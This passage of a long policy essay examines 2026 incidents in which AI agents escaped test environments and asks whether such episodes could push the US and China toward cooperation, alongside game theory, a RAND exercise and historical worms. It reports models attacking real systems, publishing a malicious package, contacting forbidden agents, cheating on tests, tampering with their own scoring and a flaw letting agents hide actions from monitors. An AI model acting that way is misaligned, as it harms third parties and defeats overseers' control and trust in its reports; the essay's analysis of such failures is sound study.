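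Anthropic soon took back part of its account. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and had been willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

Anthropic then published a longer assessment, which described experiments on the case that worried it most. In that case, Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Researchers restarted the model from points in the middle of the run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the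 earlier part of the run, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

Anthropic concluded that it should not have relied on what the model had written to make such strong claims about what the model believed. It also disclosed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which its July search had missed. Staff found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR. Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents it disclosed in July.

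Anthropic's first explanation is still in circulation. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, gives misconfigured test environments as the cause and leaves out the faults in the models. The entry is dated a day after Anthropic revised that explanation in its August statement. The OECD warns that such entries do not represent its official views, but an official who looks up the case there will find the earlier explanation.

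### OpenAI's two descriptions of July

On 21 July OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". The same statement could have supported presenting the episode as a fixable bug, since it named the flaw in the package store and the missing safeguards, and listed repairs. But OpenAI did not treat the case as closed, and said it expected such incidents to become more common.

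Five weeks later the company changed its emphasis. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the episode as a "warning shot" for the company and the world. The phrase had already appeared in a Fortune (2026) headline on 22 July, and Common Dreams had quoted Theo Bearman, a former British AI official, calling the incident "a quintessential warning shot".

OpenAI supported the phrase with evidence from records of its own training. During a training run that helped produce the research model behind most of the attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, probed network settings and tested the limits of their tools, and the training rewarded them for it. They also increasingly shared data with agents they were not supposed to contact. OpenAI suspects they picked up this habit from other training that taught agents to work together.

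The August account also included ordinary engineering failures. OpenAI had a system for monitoring the reasoning that agents write down, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face. In later trials, agents running with the instructions and controls of the public ChatGPT product were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. These figures come from OpenAI's own retrospective tests, and the company had improved the monitor with hindsight. They still give some support to the view that better controls would have prevented much of the damage.

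### Why a developer might choose either account

The bug explanation is commercially useful because customers want to hear that the fault lay in a test and that the product they use is safe. Anthropic and OpenAI both said that their public products have safeguards that the tests lacked. Politicians are also less likely to write a new law about a setting that somebody has already corrected. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington a week after the company's admission to press for the quick release of its latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI announced that no model it planned to release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face.

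Concern about liability could lead a company to describe an episode either as a bug or as unprecedented. Calling it a bug admits a mistake, but a small one, and a contractor may share the blame. Calling it unprecedented suggests that nobody could have foreseen it, which may help if a victim alleges negligence. Branch (2026), who works for the consumer group Public Citizen, rejected that defence in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, calling the episode foreseeable because OpenAI had chosen the model's capabilities, the test conditions and which safeguards to leave out.

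Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University in Canada, told The Indian Express that companies switch between the two accounts as it suits them. They describe the system as autonomous and hard to control when the harm is spectacular, and as a tool that somebody misused when it is mundane. She calls this "responsibility laundering". Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements in 2026 only partly fit her description. Each company blamed both the setting and the model, and neither combination relieves the developer of responsibility.

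An alarming account also brings prestige, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* observes that the "unprecedented" incident doubles as an advertisement. A company might also welcome rules that bind its rivals. Tom's Guide describes a coordination problem in which any company that paused alone would fall behind. A sincerely worried company would therefore ask for common rules, but so would a market leader that wanted to keep its lead or could afford compliance more easily than a newcomer.

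Both motives lead a company to make the same request, so the request is weaker evidence of motive than what the company gives up. Anthropic withdrew its reassuring account while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI published evidence that its own training had rewarded the wrong behaviour. Neither admission seems useful as advertising, though both could still be a way to earn trust. Anthropic also faced questions from Congress and a coming review by METR, which might have exposed the weaknesses anyway.

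### The dispute over "rogue" agents

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to the alarming account on technical grounds. In a post that Common Dreams reproduced, she wrote that terms such as "rogue" lead to groupthink, because people cannot tell autonomy from "faulty reward functions". A reward function is the rule that scores what a model does in training. If the rule rewards capturing flags and doesn't penalize trespassing, a model that trespasses to capture a flag has learned what its developer taught it. She also pointed to the limits of sandboxes and to the tools that developers give their agents, as she did in her comments to Booth.

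Her argument holds the developers responsible for a badly designed reward and a weak barrier, and it explains the attack without assuming that the agents wanted anything for themselves. In The Indian Express, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor, who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, come to a similar conclusion. They concede that companies neglected basic controls more than the two of them had expected, and that agents have become better at exploiting weak environments. But they do not think people are losing control of AI, because the agents were still pursuing assigned tasks and humans could intervene. They would find the case for slowing development much stronger if agents began to defeat serious attempts at control.

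Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, wrote that nobody had used the AI to do harm and that "the AI itself was the attacker." People who share his concern point to how often similar behaviour recurs. The UK AI Security Institute found that all five advanced models it examined tried to cheat in 8 to 14 per cent of runs of its hacking tests, and it regards those rates as a lower bound. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a system other than its target in about half of the runs in which it cheated.

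Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. It then tested the model in simulations where another language model simulated every computer system. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated companies and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The experiment shows that rewarded cheating can produce such behaviour. Because real training mixes contain far fewer flawed environments, it does not show how much rewarded cheating contributed to the incidents of 2026. Anthropic does not believe that cheating in training was their only cause.

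This result supports Khlaaf, who blames faulty rewards, because faulty rewards produced the behaviour. It also supports her opponents, because faulty rewards are not a problem local to one developer if every leading developer has them and cannot find them all. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems. It fixed these before using them again, but admits that some flawed environments still get through, partly because human reviewers have dismissed correct warnings. It is still disputed whether ordinary engineering can reduce such faults quickly enough as agents become more capable.

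### Four tests of a bug explanation

Officials who hear a bug explanation need some way to judge whether it is true. Four questions would help.

1. **Does the fault lie in the environment or in the model?** The best evidence comes from changing one and keeping the other the same.
2. **Does the repair prevent the next case?** The next case need not be identical. It is enough that an agent gets out by a neighbouring route.
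3. **Do other developers' systems do the same?** Recurrence counts for less if the developers share a contractor or a piece of software.
4. **Does the developer resume work unchanged?** A company that believes in its patch has no reason to stop for long.

The answer to the first question is often "both". A break-in may require both an open connection and a model that would use it, in which case removing either would have prevented it. People then tend to identify the cause as whichever one they think someone can fix. The fourth question differs from the others because it concerns what the developer believes, which may be wrong.

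Replit's explanation is fairly convincing. The agent's disobedience was a fault in the model, and the problem was not unique to Replit, since a Google coding agent destroyed a user's files that same month after misreading a failed command. But Replit's fix, keeping agents away from the live database, protects the data whatever the agents do, so it was reasonable for the company to keep selling its agent. The loss also fell on a customer who could complain, get his data back and switch to another company. It would not have been a serious mistake for an official to consider the case closed.

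Anthropic's first explanation holds up less well. The company still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, which is probably right. But when it recreated parts of the episodes in simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The environment was the same, so the difference must come from the models. The exact rates may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

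Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in the UK AI Security Institute's July test, where internet access was deliberate, so a connection left open by mistake cannot explain them. One of Anthropic's repairs, a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too treated the model's claims about a simulation as true. But Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in its trials.

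The evidence from other developers is weaker than the number of disclosures suggests. In early August the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Meta and Google then disclosed episodes of their own, but both had used the contractor Irregular, as Anthropic had. A mistake by that contractor may therefore explain how all three companies' models reached the internet, but not why they behaved differently once there. By the companies' accounts, Gemini stopped in all three of its cases, while Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and continued.

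Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks). Most of this work had resumed under new monitoring by 31 August, though some high-risk environments still awaited manual review. The interruption doesn't seem to have changed the company's direction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company from mid-August to late October, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Because the estimate compares whole years, it can't show how much a pause of a few weeks slowed progress. Outsiders also can't check it closely, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR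 had found most informative, citing the need to protect information that could help other developers.

### What the training pauses show about OpenAI

Explaining the Hugging Face break-in as a bug fails the second test, because OpenAI repaired its package store in early July and the repair held for only about a day. The explanation also fails the third test, because the attack began on OpenAI's own systems, where Irregular's mistake played no part, and other developers' models have cheated in similar ways. On the first test, OpenAI blames both its training and its missing safeguards.

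OpenAI acted on that view by pausing training. In August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also changed the rules for resuming. According to Fortune, new automated monitors are supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing it covers. Companies do not usually accept a permanent expense of that size for a fault they think they have already fixed.

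Those rules had been in force for about a month when, on 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and again paused training of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) linked the pause to a separate disclosure about agents that had exceeded their instructions on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

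During this 11-day pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws and faulty settings that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reproduces a statement in which the company said it had repaired these problems and had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Training resumed on 1 October.

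This record can reasonably be read in two ways. OpenAI's controls had improved by September, when it noticed and contained the problem, which it had failed to do in July. But the exercise also revealed several new ways out only weeks after the previous repairs, and OpenAI gave only a modest assurance about the remaining routes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that on 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

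The pauses were also short, at 25 days in total. A sceptic could say that they did OpenAI little harm and improved its reputation, since it announced them while under scrutiny. Even so, a company that wanted to present the July episode as a closed case would not have paused twice and predicted a third pause. OpenAI instead describes a cycle in which agents find flaws and the company pauses, repairs them and restarts.

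A company's promise to manage the problem may be a greater obstacle to a treaty than a claim to have fixed a bug. A later escape can discredit the claim of a fix, but a company that has promised only to manage the problem can treat each escape as part of that work. Officials could accept that the danger is serious and lasting and still leave it to the developers. Branch answers that voluntary arrangements, however useful for sharing expertise, cannot settle how much risk a society should accept.

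## Whether officials would see a shared threat or a national one

A government that doesn't want to leave developers to deal with escaping agents can still act alone, by regulating its own laboratories, protecting its own networks or trying to stay ahead of its rivals. It has more reason to negotiate with a rival if both are in danger, so the fourth premise of the trigger argument is that officials see a shared threat, one that neither side can turn against the other. An official who thinks that a rogue AI endangers both Washington and Beijing could still expect Beijing to take advantage of the confusion.

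### The common-enemy argument

No government controls a rogue AI. If it can break into computers anywhere, neither American nor Chinese officials can assume their own systems are safe. On this argument, they should put their rivalry aside to stop it.

Ronald Reagan made the best-known version of the argument, with extraterrestrials as the shared threat. He raised it with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985. Two weeks later he told pupils at a school in Maryland that the two countries would forget their "little local differences" if another species threatened the Earth. Gorbachev said in a speech in February 1987 that he would not dispute the hypothesis, but that it was early to worry about such an invasion. Reagan repeated the idea at the UN that September, but added that war was already an alien force among us. In December the two leaders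 signed a treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range nuclear missiles. They had come to see a shared danger in weapons that each had built to use against the other, so a shared threat does not have to come from outside.

The usual scientific support for the argument is the Robbers Cave experiment, which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues ran in 1954. They took 22 boys, aged about 11, to a summer camp in Oklahoma in two groups that at first did not know about each other. The groups called themselves the Eagles and the Rattlers. Once they began to compete for prizes, they insulted each other, burned flags and raided cabins. Eating together did not reduce the hostility, and the boys threw food at each other.

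The staff then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone. The boys searched together for a fault in the camp's water supply, which the staff blamed on vandals. They pooled their money to rent a film and pulled a stalled truck with a rope. By the end, Eagles made up about 36 per cent of the Rattlers' friendship choices, up from about 6 per cent, and Rattlers made up about 23 per cent of the Eagles' choices, up from about 8 per cent.

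This result is about shared tasks more than shared enemies. At a 1949 camp, Sherif had brought two hostile groups together by having them play softball against outsiders. He chose not to rely on that method in 1954, because a common enemy unites two groups by drawing a third into the conflict. That would matter little if the common enemy were a computer program, but a good deal if officials blamed the country the program came from.

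Critics have found other reasons for caution. Gina Perry's *The Lost Boys* (2018) describes a camp that Sherif ran in New York State in 1953 and wrote little about. The boys there had made friends before the staff divided them, and they would not turn on one another. They came to suspect the staff of causing the trouble. The social psychologist Michael Billig argued in the 1970s that the staff at these camps were a third group with power over the other two. They started the conflict and chose the problems that ended it, and nobody has that kind of authority over the United States and China.

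A joint effort may also have to succeed to improve relations between governments. In a 1977 experiment by Stephen Worchel and colleagues, groups that had been competing liked each other more after working together successfully, but less after a joint failure. If two governments tried to stop a spreading AI together and failed, each might blame the other.

A rivalry can survive a common enemy, as it did in China. In 1937 the Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight the invading Japanese, but each side spent part of the alliance preparing to fight the other afterward. In January 1941 Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army in the south, and full civil war resumed within a year of Japan's surrender.

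A contained episode is a harder case than any of these. Sherif's boys had a truck in front of them, and the Chinese parties had an invading army. Once people have stopped a rogue AI, officials have only a possible future threat to fight together, and they may disagree about whether it will come and whom it will hurt.

### Relative gains and threats to humanity

In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco gave a general reason why rivals may refuse to cooperate even when both would benefit. A state, he argued, asks what its partner gains as well as what it gains itself, because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. He expressed the value of an agreement to a state as

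U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds a gap between them. The value of k is higher between enemies than between allies.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that common rules on AI would be worth 10 to the United States and 14 to China, compared with no agreement. If k is 1, the agreement is worth 10 − 4 = 6 to American officials, and they accept it. If k is 3, it is worth 10 − 12 = −2, and they refuse it, although it would have made their country better off.

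Suppose that a rogue AI makes the same rules worth an extra 20 to each side. The gap is still 4, so with k at 3 the agreement is worth 30 − 12 = 18, and American officials accept. This is the common-enemy argument in Grieco's terms: a concern with relative gains doesn't rule out cooperation against a large enough danger. But the argument depends on the danger being about equal to both sides. If the extra benefit were 10 for the United States and 30 for China, because Chinese networks were easier to break into, the totals would be 20 and 44. The agreement would be worth 20 − 72 = −52 to American officials, who would see it as rescuing a rival.

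Robert Powell replied to Grieco in 1991 that states mind unequal gains mainly when the side that gains more could use its advantage in war. That condition seems to hold for AI, since both governments want it for their armed forces. A rule that only requires each side to report incidents should create a small gap in gains, but a limit on training powerful models could create a large one if either side suspected the other of cheating, or if the limit gave the side that was behind time to catch up.

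Securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver helped develop, holds that an issue becomes a matter of security when somebody presents it as a danger to the survival of something valued, and an audience accepts that this justifies exceptional measures. The thing to be protected is usually a nation or a state. In 2009 Buzan and Wæver examined attempts on a larger scale, which they call macrosecuritisation, such as campaigns against nuclear war and climate change. They argued that it is hard to rally people around humanity because nations define themselves partly against other nations, and humanity has no such rival to give people a sense of belonging together.

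Reagan's aliens would be that rival, and in principle so would a rogue AI. But unlike the aliens, the AI would have a country of origin, an owner and abilities that governments want for themselves.

Nathan Sears built on this work in a 2023 doctoral thesis on why great powers usually fail to treat dangers to all of humanity as matters for exceptional action. He argued that leaders can see the same danger as a threat to humanity or as a threat or advantage to their own nation, and that rival great powers tend to take the national view. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed to put dangerous atomic work everywhere under an international authority. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first, and the talks failed. Both governments understood what the bomb could do, but Soviet leaders saw the American monopoly on it as the immediate danger.

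Two exceptions are the 1972 ban on biological weapons and the 1987 agreement to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The United States had already renounced biological weapons after deciding that they were of little military use to it, and industry was developing substitutes for the chemicals. Neither agreement required a leading power to give up an advantage it badly wanted. Officials in Washington and Beijing both regard the most capable AI as such an advantage, so the failure of 1946 is a closer comparison for any treaty that would limit it. Sears was also looking for exceptional measures, and a treaty that only set up an incident channel would require much less.

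Diseases are a useful comparison because a virus, like an AI system outside human control, can harm rival countries alike. In 1958 a Soviet delegate proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox. The two superpowers supplied much of the vaccine and money, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The Soviet Union was also producing smallpox as a weapon, according to Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, and the weapon became more dangerous as countries stopped vaccinating. Soviet officials were therefore working with the United States to eradicate smallpox while preparing to use it against the United States.

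The COVID-19 pandemic made relations between the United States and China worse. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, which helped researchers everywhere. By March, Donald Trump was calling it "the Chinese virus", and a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry had suggested that the American army might have brought it to Wuhan. Both governments knew they shared the danger, but they also argued about who was to blame. An escaped AI would likely lead to the same argument, because people would certainly have built it.

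### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The closest thing to a direct test of the fourth premise is a role-playing exercise by RAND. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. Each two-hour run had 11 to 14 players, who played senior American officials on the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, which advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

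In the first of two turns, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on the United States. It had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Intelligence reports described similar attacks in other countries, but nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the facilitators told the players that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

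In all four runs, the players' preferred response depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to respond forcefully, including by forestalling Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they thought the United States would have to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks before the agents spread further. They saw confronting China and cooperating with it as mutually exclusive.

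The exercise therefore supports the common-enemy argument only for cases where officials accept that a rogue AI is the attacker. The players considered China a suspect at first, but once they accepted that a rogue AI was responsible, the groups in every run said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital.

That uncertainty can lead officials to confront China even when they think a rogue AI is the more likely attacker. Suppose that cooperating with China if it was the attacker would be four times as harmful as confronting China if a rogue AI was. To minimise expected harm, officials should cooperate only if they are more than 80 per cent sure that a rogue AI is responsible, because at 80 per cent the two expected harms are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). The players thought some measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating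 data centres that the attackers might have entered. These would allow time for an investigation. But Smith and colleagues found that fear of further attacks made players favour more aggressive responses.

Investigators in 2026 had an easier task than RAND's players, because nobody had died and all the main parties to the Hugging Face break-in were American. Even so, OpenAI did not acknowledge that the agents were its own until a week after Hugging Face locked them out. In RAND's scenario, the government also takes about a week to learn who is responsible.

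The players asked for several things that the government did not have, including a quick way to tell whether an AI agent's attack was accidental or deliberate. They wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI, set up in advance so that both sides would know the subject and could coordinate in a crisis. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage while the United States was dealing with the attack. The players came to believe that both countries faced the danger, but they still thought China might be able to exploit it. Even in a scenario designed to be extreme, only half of what the fourth premise requires was present.

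The exercise has serious limits as evidence. All the roles were American, so nobody played China's leaders, who might have refused the back channel or suspected the United States of inventing the rogue AI. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts at RAND or other research organisations, many chosen because they already knew the subject. Only the fourth run consisted entirely of officials. The researchers made small changes to the scenario between runs and based their findings on notes of the discussions, with no formal measure of opinion.

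The scenario also let players know for certain, from the second turn, that no state was behind the attack. Real officials would hear this from an intelligence agency or a company, with some doubt, and their rivals would have to believe it too. The agents in the scenario were also still spreading. Players who wanted to cooperate against them might have seen no need to after an episode like the one in July, in which people stopped the agents before anyone knew whose they were.

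### American officials on the danger in 2026

Officials spoke about the danger often in 2026, and the American officials closest to the talks with China described it as both shared and national. In mid-May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, the American and Chinese delegations discussed AI at a summit between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Beijing. Officials there identified people outside both governments as the shared danger. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the two sides would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said then that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that this lead was why Beijing was interested in talking at all. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins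 AI'* relays other remarks in which he said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

Bessent made his most careful statement on 10 November, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said a new dialogue between the governments would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". But he said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences and that their interests would not always coincide.

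Bessent's wording moved closer to the fourth premise between May and November. The May talks had dealt with criminals and terrorists who might misuse a model, but by November he was speaking of serious incidents and human command. The summer's episodes may be the reason, though the two governments were also preparing a summit and needed something to agree on. Washington and Beijing could also want a communication line to prevent misunderstandings between them while doubting that an AI neither controls is a serious danger.

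Trump put much more weight on the national danger. In a phone call played to a conference audience in September, he told Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". According to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, he added that people who attacked AI were serving others who did not want it to succeed, possibly including China. On that view, warnings about rogue AI could help a rival country.

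By early November Trump had softened his position. He told CBS News that the risks were manageable and that he did not "mind guardrails", but he opposed any rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He also said, wrongly, that China had no guardrails. It has had binding rules on public generative AI services since 2023. His claim still matters for the fourth premise, because he either believes it or finds it useful to say. It is unclear what safeguards he would accept, as The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* points out.

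Trump's position is close to Grieco's model with a high value of k. He judges rules by where they would leave the United States relative to China, though he does not deny that they could bring some benefit. An episode that convinced him AI was dangerous might therefore lead him to accept safeguards at home without wanting any agreement that slowed the United States. It could even strengthen his case for staying ahead if he concluded that the country with the best AI would also have the best defence against it.

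### Chinese officials on the danger

On 14 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presents this as a response to the American executives who had called for slower development. Read as a reply to them, the statement seems to dismiss the danger.

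Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that the next day Guo called on governments to strengthen safeguards promptly to prevent AI from "getting out of control", and said that no single country or company could find effective solutions on its own. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports the same remarks as his answer to questions about warnings from AI experts. Taken literally, Guo's remarks come closer to the fourth and fifth premises than anything Bessent or Trump is reported to have said.

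The two statements are consistent, given that Guo was responding on the first day to an essay published on 12 September by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The essay called for a global slowdown and said this would require cooperation with China, but it also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a "grave danger" to the world and urged the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) treats Guo's remark about fear-mongering as a reply to the warning and the call for chip restrictions, which Xinhua's report left out. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The Tribune's *China urges open, inclusive AI development amid US national security concerns* reports that Chinese experts told the newspaper that treating AI as a contest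 between two countries turns a global safety problem into geopolitics.

Amodei can consistently believe that rogue AI threatens everyone and that an authoritarian government should not have the most powerful systems. But Chinese officials who hear both claims from the same American have reason to suspect that he makes the first to justify the second. Trump suspects that warnings about AI may serve China, and Global Times suspects that they serve the United States. Even if a rogue AI belonged to no country, officials could still suspect that the people warning about it were serving a rival.

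China was also speaking of a common danger before the episodes of 2026, so its language is poor evidence that the episodes changed anyone's mind. On 5 June a spokesperson called AI a new challenge that humanity "needs to face together", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and before OpenAI had acknowledged its part, Xi gave a speech in Shanghai on building a "just and equitable" system of global AI governance, according to the title recorded in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). Such calls serve China's interests whatever its officials believe about rogue AI, because they present the United States as the obstacle and favour the UN, where China has many supporters.

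When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, he said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to prevent security risks from AI and keep it always under human control. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* and Diario Correo's *APEC 2026* (2026) both take this from Xinhua. Xi was presenting AI risk to his main rival as a shared problem, but China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 had already called for AI to remain under human control. If the summer's episodes influenced Xi, they probably gave him a better occasion to repeat this position.

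### Words and costs

In a speech in Shenzhen, Trump called AI almost entirely good, though with some "bad elements" that needed care, and said that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of it. That position seems to rule out a treaty with strong international supervision, but it leaves room for a narrow arrangement between two governments.

They may have reached one such understanding that week. According to VOA, Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks mentioned this. It also concerns what each army does with its own systems, and officials can more easily regard that as a mutual interest than a civilian agent that escapes from one country's laboratory. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, welcomed the idea but told VOA that deadly mistakes would recur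 until a catastrophic one forced governments to think again. If he is right, a contained loss-of-control episode would not be enough to make them do so.

The concessions governments are willing to make are better evidence of how they see a threat than their statements at summits. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China. According to The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*, the new rules also cover Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries. The US government's stated reason was national security, and the burden falls on China. An official who feared rogue AI might also support the rules, in the hope that fewer developers could build dangerous agents.

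The episodes showed little about how officials would react to a rival's escaped agent. Veja mentions an Australian government portal among the sites that OpenAI's agents entered in 2026, so at least one foreign state was affected. But Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. An American agent in a Chinese ministry's network would be a much harder test. Chinese officials would have to accept an American company's word that it was an accident, and American officials would have to decide how much of the record of the agent's actions to show them.

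## Computer worms as precedents for a self-spreading AI

If an American agent in a Chinese ministry's network also copied itself to machines in other countries, its developer could not end the episode alone. Each government would need others to remove the copies it could not reach. The fifth premise of the trigger argument, that officials conclude they need one another to stop the next episode, is most plausible in this case. Nobody has confirmed that an AI spread this way in 2026, but computer worms have spread since 1988, and some went further than their creators intended.

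### Six worms and the responses to them

| Worm | Spread | Damage | What stopped or slowed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, November 1988 | Perhaps 6,000 computers | Overloaded machines; cost estimates from $100,000 to $10 million | University programmers took it apart and shared fixes | The CERT Coordination Center; a conviction |
| ILOVEYOU, May 2000 | Millions of computers, by email | Overwritten files and blocked mail servers; estimates of several billion dollars | Mail filters and antivirus updates | A Philippine law; the Budapest Convention, which was already in draft |
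| Slammer, January 2003 | At least 75,000 computers | Network outages, cancelled flights, failed cash machines | Network operators blocked its traffic; administrators restarted and patched servers | A US national response team, after several worms that year |
| Conficker, from November 2008 | Several million computers | Disruption at hospitals and in armed forces | Domain registries cut it off from its author | A voluntary working group |
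| WannaCry, May 2017 | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries | Locked files; disruption at 80 or more of England's 236 NHS trusts | A researcher registered an internet address that the worm checked | Charges and sanctions; blame on North Korea |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Computers in more than 60 countries, most of them in Ukraine | Over $10 billion | Victims disconnected and rebuilt their networks | Charges and sanctions; blame on Russia |

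Most of these figures are rough. The common claim that the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet came from two guesses, one about how many computers were online and one about the share infected. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) repeats the $10 billion figure for NotPetya, which comes from a White House estimate. Slammer's figures are better because researchers measured its traffic.

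Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, lost control of his worm much as a developer might lose control of a test. He wanted it to spread unnoticed, and it deleted nothing. But he had programmed it to copy itself, one time in seven, even to a machine that reported already having a copy, so copies piled up until computers stopped working. A friend posted instructions for stopping it, but the worm had disrupted the network so badly that few people received them in time.

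Within weeks of the Morris worm, the Pentagon's research agency funded a permanent team at Carnegie Mellon University, the CERT Coordination Center, which administrators could call in an emergency. In 1990 a jury convicted Morris under a 1986 law against computer fraud, and he received probation, community service and a fine. An appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter computers without permission, not that he meant to do damage. Another worm hit NASA's network in October 1989, and the response teams that had formed by then had trouble coordinating. The next year they founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which now links hundreds of teams around the world without a treaty.

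Only one of the six worms, ILOVEYOU, was soon followed by a binding agreement. Investigators traced it to Onel de Guzman, a student in Manila, but prosecutors dropped the case because Philippine law had not made his actions a crime. The country passed a law in June 2000, too late to apply to him. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in November 2001, addresses this gap by requiring its parties to make it a crime to break into computers or damage data. It also requires them to help one another investigate.

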